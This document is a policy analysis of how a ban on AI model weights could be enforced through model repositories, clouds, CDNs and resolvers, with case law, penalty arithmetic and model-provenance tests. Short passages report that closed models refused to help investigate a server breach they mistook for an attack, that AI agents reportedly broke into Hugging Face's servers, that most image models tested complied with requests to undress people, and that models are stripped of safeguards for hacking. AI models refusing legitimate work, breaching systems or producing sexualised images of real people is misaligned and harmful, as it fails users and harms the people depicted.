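On June 25, 2026, the researchers collected the most-liked Spaces in 14 categories, up to 100 in each. A language model then searched the source code of those that produce images or video for any step that checks users' requests or the output. Only 3% checked the output, and none checked the requests or uploaded pictures. A letter from the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress gave the number of Spaces as nearly 500, so only about 15 had any check. The language model may have misread some of the code, and it would have missed a safeguard inside the image model itself.

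The second test covered that possibility. The researchers gave an AI-generated picture of a person to each of the nine models behind the highest-ranked image-editing Spaces and asked it, in one plain sentence, to undress the person, and seven of the models complied.

For the third test, they published image-editing Spaces of their own and recorded what people asked for. The Spaces returned an error message to everyone instead of a picture. In a week they received 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. An AI model classed 73% of the requests as sexual, and the researchers checked a sample by hand. Of the sexual requests, 83% asked to undress or sexualize the person in the picture, and 95% of the people targeted were women. In 6.7% of the sexual requests, or roughly 53, the target was a minor.

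Bouchaud and Semenzin regard 73% as a lower bound, because they had not advertised their Spaces as sexual. But the figure could also be too high for Hugging Face as a whole, because people who want to undress someone may try one Space after another until one works, and so turn up more often in a Space that always fails. They also could not tell how many of the pictures showed real people. Their evidence on safeguards comes from the Spaces' own code and from models that anyone can test, so it is firmer than their evidence on demand.

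Two days after the study came out, Senator Margaret Hassan, the senior Democrat on the Joint Economic Committee, wrote to Hugging Face's chief executive. The company had reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards of some image-editing tools, and had said that it was not technically possible to filter requests or scan outputs across the whole platform. Hassan asked what the company had tried, and how many tools it had identified and removed. On August 5, AI Forensics' project page, *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), announced a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can produce such images. The group had run it on Hugging Face and found Spaces that could produce them.

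The prototype makes Hugging Face's claim look doubtful, at least for testing the apps rather than monitoring every request, though it doesn't prove that the company could check 1.5 million Spaces at a reasonable cost. A host that faces no penalty for leaving such tools online has little reason to find out how much it could detect.

### Models sold for hacking

Hugging Face's content policy also prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code. In early October 2026 it removed a model that its uploader had explicitly marketed for offensive hacking. The uploader had made it by altering a leading Chinese open model so that it no longer refused harmful requests. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found that several of the same person's other models, advertised as free of restrictions, were still online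 in November, as were models that other uploaders promoted for cyberattacks. Hugging Face did not answer when he asked why it had removed one model and left the rest.

Some users suspected Nvidia, which had agreed to buy the company a month earlier. But according to Qazinform's *Download AI models before it's too late*, a cybersecurity publication that examined the removal found no evidence of Nvidia's involvement and attributed the removal to a breach of the content policy.

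The policy is hard to apply because many people remove a model's safeguards without having an attack in mind. In July, Stokel-Walker counted more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face labeled as having had their safeguards removed. Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, later counted more than 29,000 repositories that advertised models as uncensored or without safeguards, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. The second search was probably broader, so the two figures don't measure growth.

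Tech Against Terrorism wants public repositories to prohibit models of this kind. Yacine Jernite, who leads Hugging Face's work on machine learning and society, told CBS News that some of the group's recommendations were incompatible with open research and could make the wider ecosystem less safe. He argued that a model that refuses fewer requests is not necessarily harmful, citing his own company's experience. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July, advanced closed models refused to help investigate because they mistook the work for an attack, so Hugging Face used Chinese open models instead.

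Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepted in Stokel-Walker's article that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but he thought offering models without them to everyone was a different matter. The same disagreement would arise over a compute ban. Hugging Face objects to a rule that would remove thousands of models that some users find valuable, and a ban on the most capable open models would remove more valuable ones.

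Tech Against Terrorism found that copies without safeguards appear within three days of a popular open model's release, and in one case within a day. A host that relied on occasional reports would therefore always be behind the newest copies.

Even when nobody defends a file, the host may find it late. In May 2026 Hugging Face removed a repository that imitated an OpenAI release and installed password-stealing software on Windows computers. The site had logged 244,000 downloads by then, according to CSO Online's *Malicious Hugging Face model masquerading as OpenAI release hits 244K downloads* (2026). Automated programs may account for many of those downloads, but the case still suggests that a clear rule and a host that wants to enforce it don't guarantee removal before a file has spread.

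### Five thousand dollars for every user

The TikTok law, which Congress passed in April 2024, left companies much less discretion. From January 19, 2025, companies other than ByteDance faced penalties if they kept serving TikTok to people in the United States. The Congressional Research Service explains that the law did not penalize ByteDance for refusing to sell the app.

*15 U.S.C. Chapter 123* applies to app stores and other software marketplaces, and to anyone "providing internet hosting services to enable the distribution, maintenance, or updating" of the app for users within US borders. Its definition of a hosting service covers storage and computing resources for websites and online services, and expressly includes file hosting, cloud hosting, virtual server rental and domain name server hosting. Amazon, Google and Oracle all appeared to provide TikTok with cloud services, and a traffic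 analysis pointed to at least ten suppliers.

A company that broke the rule faced a civil penalty of up to $5,000 for each US user who accessed, maintained or updated the app through its service. For a company that served all of TikTok's 170 million US users, the maximum was:

170,000,000 × $5,000 = $850 billion

That is more than twice Apple's sales of about $391 billion in its 2024 financial year. A court would be unlikely to impose it, but even 1% would be $8.5 billion. The companies also could not plead ignorance, because Congress had named TikTok and ByteDance in the law.

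After the Supreme Court upheld the law on January 17, TikTok asked the outgoing Biden administration to assure its suppliers that they would not be punished. The White House said only that enforcement would fall to the next administration. On the evening of January 18, a few hours before the deadline, Apple and Google removed TikTok and other ByteDance apps, such as the video editor CapCut, from their US stores. Oracle, which stored American users' data, reportedly told staff to begin shutting down TikTok's servers the same evening. The app stopped working nationwide. TikTok may have shut itself down before any supplier cut it off, so the blackout is weaker evidence of how hosts behave than the removals are of how app stores behave.

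The next morning, a day before he became president, Donald Trump posted that he would issue an order on Monday and that no company would be liable for helping keep TikTok online before then. By the afternoon the app was working again. Oracle and Akamai, which runs one of the largest CDNs, reportedly resumed service relying on that post. It is less clear what Amazon and Fastly, another CDN operator, did that weekend.

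On January 20, Trump ordered the attorney general not to enforce the law for 75 days and to write to TikTok's suppliers confirming that they had not violated it. Apple and Google still did not restore the apps until February 13, reportedly after receiving letters from the Justice Department promising that they would not be fined. The department also sent assurances to Amazon, Akamai, Fastly, Oracle and others.

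Apple and Google may have been more cautious than Oracle because they had less to lose by waiting. People who already had TikTok on their phones could keep using it, so the stores lost some commission and a few weeks of new downloads. If Oracle had waited, TikTok would have stopped working for everyone and Oracle would have lost a major customer's business.

The order did not repeal the law. Federal authorities generally have five years to seek a civil penalty, and a later attorney general might not feel bound by the letters. The suppliers evidently considered that risk small. Every company named in the law changed its behavior between January 18 and February 14 because the expected enforcement changed, although the text of the law stayed the same.

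People in the United States could not easily get around TikTok's restriction while it lasted. They reportedly could not reach accounts they had created in the United States, even through a virtual private network, which disguises a user's location. A new account registered abroad did work. TikTok could keep people out because it ran the service. A model repository that blocked downloads only in the United States would have no such control over someone who downloaded the file once through a foreign connection.

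Apple and Google's treatment of nudification apps is a useful comparison because the companies are the same and the penalty is weaker. *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe* (Daffalla, Chao and Zeng, 2026) reports that they have begun to remove apps marketed as nudifiers. Many face-swapping apps that can do the same thing have few safeguards and remain available. *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman, 2026) cites one investigation that put the two companies' combined revenue from apps with this ability at $3.9 billion, and another that found a network of more than 400 apps that could be used to make deepfakes. The article is an opinion piece, and the revenue figure includes Grok, a general-purpose chatbot. Still, much like Hugging Face, the two companies remove products that advertise a forbidden purpose but tend to leave up those that merely allow it.

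The European Commission began to press the app stores on December 2, 2026, when the EU's ban on nudification systems took effect. It asked Apple, Google and Meta how they kept such apps from spreading through their services, according to *Regulamentul UE privind inteligența artificială interzice aplicațiile de „nudificare” neconsensuală*, a Romanian news report. It is too early to tell whether the companies will remove more of these apps in response.

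### Tornado Cash and Craigslist

Code on GitHub is more like model weights than a social media app is. On August 8, 2022, the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that mixes people's cryptocurrency so that outsiders can't trace it. The Treasury said criminals had used it to launder more than $7 billion, including money stolen by North Korean hackers. American companies may not deal with a sanctioned party, and they can owe civil penalties even if they do so unknowingly. The maximum penalty at the time was the greater of about $330,000 or twice the value of the transaction.

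GitHub removed the Tornado Cash project's pages the same day and suspended the accounts of several of its developers, although the Treasury had not said that publishing the code was illegal. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, uploaded a copy for teaching and research with EFF's legal support, and GitHub left it online. In September the Treasury published guidance that Americans could lawfully copy and share the code. GitHub then restored the project in a read-only form.

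GitHub's quick response is less encouraging for a weights ban than it looks, because the company was acting against sanctioned users rather than a file. Green's copy contained the same code and stayed up because Green was not under sanctions. A treaty that listed only a banned model's developer would leave hosts free to carry everyone else's copies.

Craigslist, the classified advertising site, went further than the law required. In March 2018 Congress passed the sex-trafficking law that created the exception to Section 230. The law also made it a federal crime, with up to ten years in prison, to run a website with the intent to promote or facilitate someone else's prostitution. Craigslist closed its entire US personals section within two days of the Senate vote, before the president had signed the bill, even though most of the ads came from people looking for a date. It said it could not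 take the risk without endangering its other services.

By early 2021, prosecutors had brought only one case under the new crime, according to the US Government Accountability Office. Craigslist had closed its personals section without waiting to see how the Justice Department would interpret the law, and the section stayed closed. Nobody had offered Craigslist the kind of assurance that TikTok's suppliers received.

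### Who asks for the removal

A more severe penalty doesn't always make hosts act faster. In *The Impact of Incentives on Notice and Take-down* (2008), the computer scientists Tyler Moore and Richard Clayton compared how long several kinds of illegal website stayed online. Phishing sites, which imitate a bank to steal its customers' passwords, lasted between two and four days on average, and many disappeared within hours. Sites with images of child sexual abuse lasted about a month on average, although such images are among the most severely punished material online.

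Moore and Clayton attributed the difference to the incentives of the people asking for removal, which they concluded mattered more than the available penalties or the tricks that criminals used to stay online. Banks were losing money, so they hired specialist firms that contacted hosts anywhere in the world and kept asking. The Internet Watch Foundation dealt directly with hosts in Britain, but it passed reports about foreign sites to the police or a hotline in the country concerned. The study's data mostly date from 2007, and hotlines may work faster now.

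A developer whose weights have leaked has the same motive as a bank to seek removal, and Meta did so when it sent a notice over LLaMA. A developer that published a banned model on purpose would not complain, so the speed of removal would probably depend on how quickly a public body found copies and notified the hosts.

### Weighing the fine against the customer

Simple arithmetic helps explain why these companies behaved so differently. Let V be what a host gains by keeping a customer or file, F the penalty for keeping it, and p the chance that the host will have to pay. A host that cares only about money keeps the customer or file when V is greater than p × F. It breaks even when p = V/F.

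Suppose a cloud company earns $1 billion a year from a customer like TikTok and could be fined $850 billion for serving it. The company breaks even if the chance of enforcement is 1 in 850, or about 0.12%. If it expects a court to impose only 1% of the maximum, or $8.5 billion, it breaks even at about 12%. On January 18, the suppliers didn't know the chance of enforcement and had no assurance against it, so dropping TikTok made sense in either case.

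Trump's post lowered p, the chance of being fined. But the company would earn only about $205 million from the customer in 75 days, so it would break even against the full fine at a p of about 1 in 4,100. Either the suppliers trusted the new president almost completely, or they never expected to pay anything close to the maximum. The second explanation seems more likely, and it suggests that an enormous fine deters less than its size implies. Companies may also have cared about the new president's goodwill, which the formula leaves out.

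GitHub earned almost nothing from hosting Tornado Cash's code, so even a small chance of a $330,000 penalty was enough reason to remove it. Craigslist charged nothing for most personal advertisements, and its managers also risked prison. That risk can't be included in the formula, because a company can't serve a manager's sentence.

On Hugging Face, the penalty F was close to zero for most of the models that journalists complained about, so the formula predicts that the company would keep them. It removed some anyway, because bad publicity also hurts a company. But checking models takes staff time, so a host has a reason to stop checking once the complaints stop. Civitai's case shows that F need not be a fine. A payment processor can cut off a site's income without going to court, which makes p, the probability of being penalized, much higher than it would be under most laws.

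Suppose a popular open model is on a banned list, and carrying it is worth $50,000 a year to a repository in subscriptions and goodwill.

| Maximum penalty | How large it is | Chance of paying at which the host breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory copyright damages for one work | $150,000 | 33% |
| A flat fine | $1 million | 5% |
| The TikTok formula, with 200,000 US downloaders | $1 billion | 0.005% |

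A host might risk the first of these penalties if it thought a lawsuit unlikely, but it would have to be almost certain of escaping enforcement to risk the last. Under the TikTok formula, a single model with about 2.6 million US downloaders would produce a fine as large as the $12.9 billion that Nvidia agreed to pay for Hugging Face.

The example assumes that the host knows which file is banned, as TikTok's suppliers knew which app the law named. A host that had to judge every upload itself might close a whole section, as Craigslist did.

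Raising a fine also stops adding deterrence once the fine exceeds what the host can lose. A volunteer with $10,000 in the bank would lose no more to a $1 billion fine than to a $1 million one. If that volunteer runs the site anonymously from a country outside the treaty, p is close to zero, and no fine will change what the site carries.

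## Can liability reach clouds, content delivery networks and network operators?

If a model repository refused to cooperate, a government could turn to the companies that provide its infrastructure. Much of the case law on such companies involves Cloudflare, an American firm unrelated to Amazon's CloudFront. It runs one of the largest CDNs and a free public domain name resolver, 1.1.1.1. Rightsholders in several countries have sued it because pirate websites are among its customers.

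### What each company can see and cut off

The conditions for exemption from liability under section 512 and the Digital Services Act are strictest for companies that store files, looser for those that cache them and loosest for those that only carry them, mainly because these companies have different amounts of control over the files. A repository keeps a model until someone deletes it, and can delete that model without removing anything else. A CDN's copy expires after a set time, and if the CDN deletes it early, it fetches a new one from the original server at the next request. An access provider keeps no copy.

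| Company | What it can see | The smallest thing it can usually cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Model repository | The file, its name and description, and the uploader's account | One file |
| Cloud storage provider | Its customer's account, the amount stored and, unless the customer has encrypted it, the content | One file, if someone says where it is |
| CDN | The addresses that users request and the data passing through, perhaps only in chunks | Often a whole website |
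| Domain name resolver | The names of the sites that users look up | A whole domain name |
| Access provider | The site's name or numeric address, and the volume of traffic | A whole site or address |

Cloud companies usually encrypt what they store but often hold the keys, so they could read a file if they had a reason to. A customer can hide a private copy of the weights by encrypting it before uploading, because the provider can then see the size of the data but not its contents. But a public download site has to give every visitor a readable file, so a regulator could find the model there and report it to the cloud provider.

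If Amazon learned that its customer Hugging Face was storing banned weights, it would probably ask Hugging Face to delete them, since closing the account would take millions of lawful models offline. Amazon could more easily cut off a small site that existed mainly to distribute banned models.

### Does a CDN help the sites it serves?

Courts in California and Tokyo reached opposite conclusions. In *Mon Cheri Bridals, LLC v. Cloudflare, Inc.* (2021), shops selling knock-offs were using copyrighted photographs that belonged to two online sellers of wedding dresses. Whenever the two companies got one site closed, another replaced it, so they sued Cloudflare, which many of the shops used. They claimed that Cloudflare contributed to the infringement by speeding up the sites and protecting them from attack.

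Judge Chhabria ruled for Cloudflare without a trial. Under the test at the time, a provider that knew about infringement could be liable if it significantly magnified the infringement or was an essential step in it. The dress companies' only evidence about speed was Cloudflare's advertising, which didn't show that faster pages led to more infringement. Deleting the pictures from Cloudflare's cache wouldn't have stopped the infringement, because shoppers would still have received them from the original server.

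Cloudflare's service conceals which company hosts a site, and he thought Cloudflare might still be liable if this made it harder to complain to the host. But Cloudflare told complainants who the host was and forwarded their complaints. Since *Cox*, American plaintiffs have had a harder task, because they must show that a provider intended the infringement.

The Japanese case concerned two pirate sites that carried more than 4,000 manga titles and drew over 300 million visits a month at their peak. Four publishers sent Cloudflare notices between April 2020 and November 2021, and sued the company in February 2022. In November 2025 the Tokyo District Court (2025) rejected their main claim, that Cloudflare itself was transmitting the manga. It reasoned that the sites' operator had put the files on the original server and set up the CDN to fetch them.

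The court nevertheless held that Cloudflare had aided the operator's infringement and ordered it to pay about ¥501 million (roughly $3.3 million) plus interest. The court put the publishers' losses at about ¥3.6 billion, but they had sued for only part of that, according to *Victory Against Cloudflare, Inc. (Copyright Infringement Judgment)* (2025), a statement by Shueisha, one of the publishers.

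Cloudflare could not use Japan's safe harbor. The court found that it could have recognized the piracy by opening the pages listed in the notices, where every title was labeled "Raw-Free" and every page had the site's own watermark. It was also technically able to stop serving the sites. The court gave it a month from receiving the notices to do so, according to Matsuo (2026), a lawyer who analyzed the ruling for Westlaw Japan. Cloudflare unsuccessfully objected that the notices lacked the extra statement that section 512 requires in a complaint to a cache.

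The judges also gave weight to the operator's anonymity. When American courts ordered Cloudflare to identify the operator, it had the address of an unrelated beer warehouse for one site and only a country, Vietnam, for the other. Ebata (2026) argues in *Don't Aid pirates* that the ruling would not automatically extend to CDNs that properly check their customers' identities. Cloudflare has appealed to Japan's Intellectual Property High Court, arguing that neutral infrastructure should not be responsible for other people's content (Sekiguchi, 2026, *Cloudflare files Japan appeal brief in landmark manga-piracy case*).

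Both courts accepted that the websites could have kept operating without Cloudflare. Judge Chhabria concluded from this that the CDN wasn't essential to the infringement, while the Tokyo judges concluded that withdrawing the service wouldn't unduly restrict the site operator's freedom of expression.

A regulator could probably show that a CDN matters more for model weights than for wedding photographs, because weights are so much larger. Suppose a site keeps a 131-gigabyte model on one server with a connection of 10 gigabits a second. The server can send 108,000 gigabytes a day, enough for about 820 complete downloads. Cloudflare's cache answers 95% to 99% of requests for sites made up of fixed files, according to figures from its website that the Tokyo court cited. If a CDN worked as well for weights, the original server would handle only 1% to 5% of requests, and the site could supply roughly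 16,000 to 82,000 downloads a day.

The Tokyo ruling would be harder to apply to a general repository such as Hugging Face. Cloudflare could stop caching for a whole domain but not for a single item, and it argued that cutting off the sites would be excessive. The court disagreed, partly because it thought the other manga on the sites encouraged the infringement in question. A similar argument would work against a site devoted to banned weights, but not against Hugging Face, where most models are lawful and unrelated to the banned one.

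The Japanese claim also depended on a rule that makes people who help with a civil wrong liable for the victim's losses. The publishers could point to lost manga sales. Hardly anyone could show a comparable loss from the spread of a banned model, so a compute ban would need its own penalty for CDNs.

### When a cache lasts for a year

A German dispute may decide whether EU law treats a CDN as a cache or as a host. In June 2019 Universal Music's German branch complained to Cloudflare about DDL-Music, a site that linked to pirated copies of an album by the singer Sarah Connor. The songs were on other companies' servers. Universal obtained a preliminary injunction requiring Cloudflare to stop providing its CDN to the site. If Cloudflare disobeyed, it faced a fine of up to €250,000, or its managing director faced up to six months in prison, according to TorrentFreak's *Piracy Liability Dispute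 Between Universal Music and Cloudflare Reaches EU’s Highest Court*.

In November 2023 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne held Cloudflare liable in the case for its CDN service but not for its resolver, as IPKat's *Cloudflare liable for copyright infringement by providing CDN services* (2024) explains. Cloudflare appealed to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which asked the EU's Court of Justice how to decide whether a CDN operator is itself making the music available to the public. The EU court has apparently not answered yet.

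Universal argues that Cloudflare is a host because it caches some files for up to a year. Music Business Worldwide's *Will Europe’s top court give record companies a powerful new tool* reports that Cloudflare relies on the Digital Services Act, which it interprets as expressly listing CDNs among caching services. The German judges seemed open to considering why a CDN keeps a file instead of how long. On that view, a copy kept only to speed up delivery could still count as a cached copy even if the CDN keeps it for a year.

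A government trying to stop delivery of a banned model would prefer Universal's interpretation, because a clear complaint that a CDN is delivering the model could end the CDN's exemption if it is a host but not if it is a cache.

### Orders to block an address

Italy's communications regulator, AGCOM, avoided these questions by fining Cloudflare for disobeying an order. AGCOM runs Piracy Shield, a system that aims to block the domain names and IP addresses of pirate sites, mainly for live sports, within 30 minutes of a rightsholder's report. In February 2025 it ordered Cloudflare to make reported sites unreachable. Cloudflare could comply through its resolver, by changing how it routed traffic, or by any other method with the same result.

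Cloudflare refused, arguing that it could not filter the resolver without slowing it down, according to TorrentFreak's *Italy Fines Cloudflare €14 Million for Refusing to Block Pirate Sites*. AGCOM notified Cloudflare of a €14.25 million fine on January 8, 2026. AGCOM commissioner Elisa Giomi voted against the fine, Il Sole 24 Ore reported. AGCOM had to prove only that Cloudflare had failed to carry out the order, not that it had contributed to any particular infringement.

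Cloudflare challenged the fine in March, but the administrative court for Lazio, the region around Rome, rejected its case that summer. Cloudflare had complained that Piracy Shield blocked legitimate sites by mistake and that AGCOM relied on reports from the Serie A football league without thoroughly investigating them. The judges held that AGCOM could give orders to providers anywhere in the world if the illegal activity affected users in Italy, according to De Agostini (2026), in *Piracy Shield, il TAR del Lazio respinge i ricorsi di Cloudflare*. They also held that the Digital Services Act leaves such orders and penalties to national law. Cloudflare said it would appeal, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Piracy Shield*.

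Of the four main Cloudflare cases, the Italian one would help a weights ban most. A regulator could publish the address of a site offering banned models, order CDNs and resolvers to make it unreachable, and fine those that didn't. Using this method against one model on Hugging Face would block the others too, since a resolver receives only the site's name.

A Paris court has limited what a blocking order can require. In April 2026 it ordered Cloudflare to block sites showing pirated Formula 1 and MotoGP races. The broadcaster Canal+ later complained that 31 sites were still available and asked for €50,000 per site per day, or €1.55 million a day. On September 17 the court refused, according to Clubic's *Canal+ réclamait 1,55 million d’euros par jour à Cloudflare*. It held that Cloudflare had to make genuine efforts but did not have to guarantee that the sites stayed unreachable.

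Canal+'s own figures showed that Cloudflare had blocked 72.6% of the domain names covered by court decisions. The judge took this as evidence of good faith, and held that Cloudflare wasn't responsible when a site moved to a rival CDN. But Cloudflare blocked only three of 16 MotoGP sites, and two of those were back the following week, according to Phonandroid's *Défaite de Canal+ dans sa lutte contre le piratage sportif*. One had changed CDN and the other was using a mirror address. A site distributing weights could also change CDN without moving its files, so a government would need orders against all the large CDNs.

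Like the Cologne court, the Paris court did not make Cloudflare block sites through its resolver. The Munich appeal court (OLG München), in *Kein Anspruch gegen den Internetzugangsprovider auf DNS-Blocking* (2024), also made it difficult to get a block from an access provider. A rightsholder must first show that it has no other reasonable remedy, and may have to seek urgent relief abroad against those more directly involved. A government that had to meet the same test would need to pursue the uploader and the repository before the access provider.

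### Storing a model and running it for customers

People can use a model without downloading it if a company runs it for them. Most people have little other choice with the largest models. A model with a trillion one-byte weights needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory. Nvidia's H200, a widely used AI chip, has 141 gigabytes, so running the model takes eight of them. A powerful gaming computer might have 24 or 32 gigabytes of graphics memory.

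Someone who runs such a model is therefore a much larger customer than someone who only stores it. Storing 1,000 gigabytes at two cents per gigabyte costs $20 a month, while renting eight H200s at $3 an hour each costs about $17,500. A cloud company would notice if it lost the larger customer, and it has a commercial reason to know who is paying.

How much a cloud company knows about a model depends on the service it sells. Some companies choose models themselves, load them onto their own machines and charge customers for the answers. Such a company knows which models it runs, and an inspector could check by opening an account and reading the catalog. It would also struggle to claim that it is a passive host. In June 2026 the EU's Court of Justice held that a provider can use the hosting defense only if its role is purely passive, according to a law firm's summary, Potter Clarkson's *CJEU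 rules on hosting defence for EU platforms*. Matheson's *CJEU clarifies the limits of the hosting safe harbour for online platforms* adds that a provider can lose the defense if it controls the content, even through an automatic algorithm and without knowing that the content is illegal. The ruling concerned online platforms rather than AI, but choosing and running a model seems a clearer case of control.

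Other customers upload their own weights to a service that runs them. The cloud company may not know what the model is, but its software has to read the file to load it. A law could require the company to check the file against an official list at that point.

Customers who rent a bare server and install everything themselves are the hardest to supervise. The cloud company sees how many chips they use, for how long, and how much data enters and leaves. A banned model looks the same from outside as a lawful one with the same design, because both perform the same kind of arithmetic with different numbers. The cloud company controls the machine and could often inspect its memory, but businesses rent servers on the understanding that it won't. Some chips can also encrypt data during use to keep the server's owner from reading it. In the EU, a law requiring cloud companies to search every customer's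 server would probably conflict with the ban on general monitoring.

A regulator could still find a business that offers a banned model to the public on rented servers. The business has to advertise, so the regulator could buy access, gather evidence and notify the cloud company. The cloud company could then switch off the servers, and all the business's customers would lose access at once. Deleting a stored file, by contrast, does not affect copies that people have already downloaded. A company that let only its own staff use the model would leave no public trace.

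A duty on clouds not to run banned models would therefore be easier to enforce than a duty not to store them, at least when the cloud company offers the models itself or loads them for customers. For rented servers, a law could require the company to verify large customers' identities and stop serving them after notice. The Tokyo judges' emphasis on anonymity offers some support for identity checks. Cloud companies can also act quickly against a customer named in a law, as Oracle reportedly did when it began shutting down TikTok's servers.

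These duties would have less effect on smaller models. A model with 70 billion weights, quantized to half a byte each, takes up about 35 gigabytes and can run on two gaming graphics cards. A large model could also run on a cloud in a country outside the treaty. Its users would only need to send and receive text, so a government would have to block the service's address to stop them, as Italy tries to do with pirate sports streams.

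## Can a host recognise a banned model, and what else would it remove?

To obey a ban, a host has to find the banned files among millions of lawful ones. It can recognize an exact copy with little computation and almost no errors. But people alter popular models in thousands of ways, and finding the altered versions requires a statistical test that sometimes identifies the wrong model.

### Exact copies

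SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file of any size into a code of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same code, and the chance that two different files share a code is negligible. If a regulator published the codes of banned files, a host could compute the code of each upload and check it against the list, without knowing how the developer trained the model. Llama 3 70B takes up 131 gigabytes, so a processor that hashes one gigabyte a second would need a little over two minutes to compute its code. Hugging Face already computes SHA-256 codes for large files.

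Changing a single number in a file completely changes its hash, so a hash list finds only exact copies. Image and video platforms have partly solved this problem with perceptual hashing, which gives similar hashes to pictures that look alike, but it still misses some copies. After a gunman livestreamed his attack on mosques in Christchurch in March 2019, Facebook said it had removed 1.5 million copies of the video in 24 hours, 1.2 million of which it blocked at upload. The other 300,000 were uploaded before being removed, and Facebook had to add more than 800 visually distinct variants to its database.

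Nobody has an equally established tool for weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists methods for tracing models among 16 unsolved technical challenges.

Hugging Face could go slightly beyond matching whole-file hashes. Its storage system deduplicates files block by block, according to TecnoAndroid's *NVIDIA vuole comprare Hugging Face*, so it can detect blocks it already holds. Comparing blocks could catch a banned model that someone had split into different files or repackaged with a new description. It would rarely catch a compressed or further-trained version, because compression and training change numbers throughout the file.

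### How one model becomes thousands

Suppose one of a model's weights is 0.5273. Quantization might round it to 0.53, and further training might move it to 0.5271. Merging the model with another, in which the matching weight is 0.5391, might average the two to 0.5332. Each of these methods can change billions of other weights too. The new model keeps much of what the original learned, but its files have new hashes.

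*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived if its maker took another model's weights and then trained, quantized or merged them. Copying only the architecture, or design, doesn't count. A ban could adopt this definition, but it would also have to say whether adapters for a banned model are banned. Adapters are add-on files, like those on Civitai, that often contain none of the original weights but are of little use without them. Most generative models that people adapt on Hugging Face use adapters, according to *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025).

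*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. Some lineages ran to nearly 40 generations. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 documented derivatives over five generations. Only 18 came directly from IBM's file, and 13 of those were quantized copies. The other 128 descended from two versions that users had trained further. A regulator who looked only for models made directly from IBM's would have found about an eighth of the family.

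The largest families are far bigger. By August 2026, users had made more than 150,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen, according to 钛媒体's *全球开源AI大洗牌，中国开源模型加速崛起* (2026). By the end of November, the total was more than 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), a Chinese news report on Hugging Face's survey. Both figures cover derivatives of every Qwen model, so a ban on a single Qwen model would affect fewer.

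A derivative can also reach more people than the original. In late October 2026, Hugging Face's Models page showed 117,000 downloads for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and 1.38 million for a quantized version that an Austrian research group had uploaded. Automated programs may account for some of the difference, but a ban that covered only DeepSeek's file would have missed most of the recorded downloads.

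These family trees are incomplete because Laufer and colleagues could count only the links that uploaders had recorded. Fewer than 30% of models on Hugging Face name their parent, according to *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*.

### Testing whether one model descends from another

Researchers have begun to test whether one model was derived from another without relying on the uploader to say so. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a test that only requires sending a model questions, so it would work even on a model that a company runs on its own servers.

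The tester sends the same random, unfinished pieces of text to the suspect model, the possible parent and a group of unrelated "control" models, avoiding text with an obvious continuation because every model would produce the same token. For each piece, the tester records the first token that each model produces, then calculates how often the suspect's tokens match those of each other model. Descendants usually match their parent more often than they match unrelated models.

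If the suspect agrees with a banned model on 1,500 of 3,000 prompts (50%) and with the most similar control on 1,200 (40%), a gap that large would almost never arise by chance, so the researchers conclude that the suspect descends from the banned model. If it agreed with the banned model on only 1,230 prompts (41%), chance would produce a gap of that size about one time in five, so they would not draw that conclusion. The suspect must agree with the banned model significantly more often than with any control, and the researchers use a stricter threshold when there are more controls.

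Nikolić and colleagues tried this on more than 600 models from Hugging Face. With 3,000 prompts per model, the test found 80% to 90% of the descendants, and 90% to 95% of its reports were correct. When the researchers named a suspected parent in advance, almost every report was correct. That version suits a ban, because a regulator would already have a list of banned models.

The test made more false reports as the researchers added prompts, because it picked up weaker similarities between unrelated models. Two medical models, for example, may give similar answers because their developers used similar data. The choice of controls mattered even more. When the researchers picked only four controls at random, fewer than 10% of reports on the more varied set of models were correct. They tested only small models, with up to 4 billion weights, and assumed nobody was trying to hide a model's origin.

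A repository has the actual weights, so it can use more direct evidence. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) compares two models' weights without running either model. Models of this kind share some structure because developers train them in similar ways, so the method subtracts that common part and compares what is left. On the paper's benchmarks, every model made by fine-tuning, merging, pruning (removing weights) or quantizing a given original scored higher for similarity to that original than every unrelated model.

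Their method also distinguished descendants from distilled models, which developers train to imitate another model's answers. A distilled model can behave much like the original without containing any of its weights. To ban distilled models too, negotiators would need a different test and a different definition of descent.

Thakur and Khoury's benchmarks included versions of GPT-2, a 2019 language model that is tiny by current standards. They also checked ten public models of the LLaMA-2 type and correctly identified three as related and seven as unrelated. Seven correct answers are little evidence of how often the method would wrongly flag a lawful model. Even with a true false alarm rate of 35%, the method would clear seven unrelated models in a row about one time in 20. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was below 0.01%, researchers would need to test about 30,000 unrelated models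 without a mistake.

A test for shared ancestry can also flag a lawful model. Suppose a company publishes a lawful model, then continues training it until it exceeds the limit and publishes the result. The two models are closely related, but only the second is banned. Thakur and Khoury's score is symmetric, so it doesn't show which model came first. A host that relied on the score alone might delete the lawful original and everything that users had made from it.

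*Witness Overlap* (2026) works out which of two models came first by comparing them with other members of their family, called witnesses. When the researchers quantized every model in three families, the test put all 37 parent-child pairs in the right order using all the witnesses, and 93% to 97% of them using one. It also usually placed a merged model below the family's original model, but it could not identify the models that had been merged, so a host couldn't use it to tell whether one of them was banned.

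### Why most flags would be wrong

A test that is 95% accurate on a researcher's benchmark can still be wrong about most of the models it flags on a repository. Most of the models in Nikolić and colleagues' benchmarks were descendants of a model on their list, whereas nearly every model on Hugging Face would be unrelated to the banned one. Even a low false-alarm rate would therefore flag many unrelated models.

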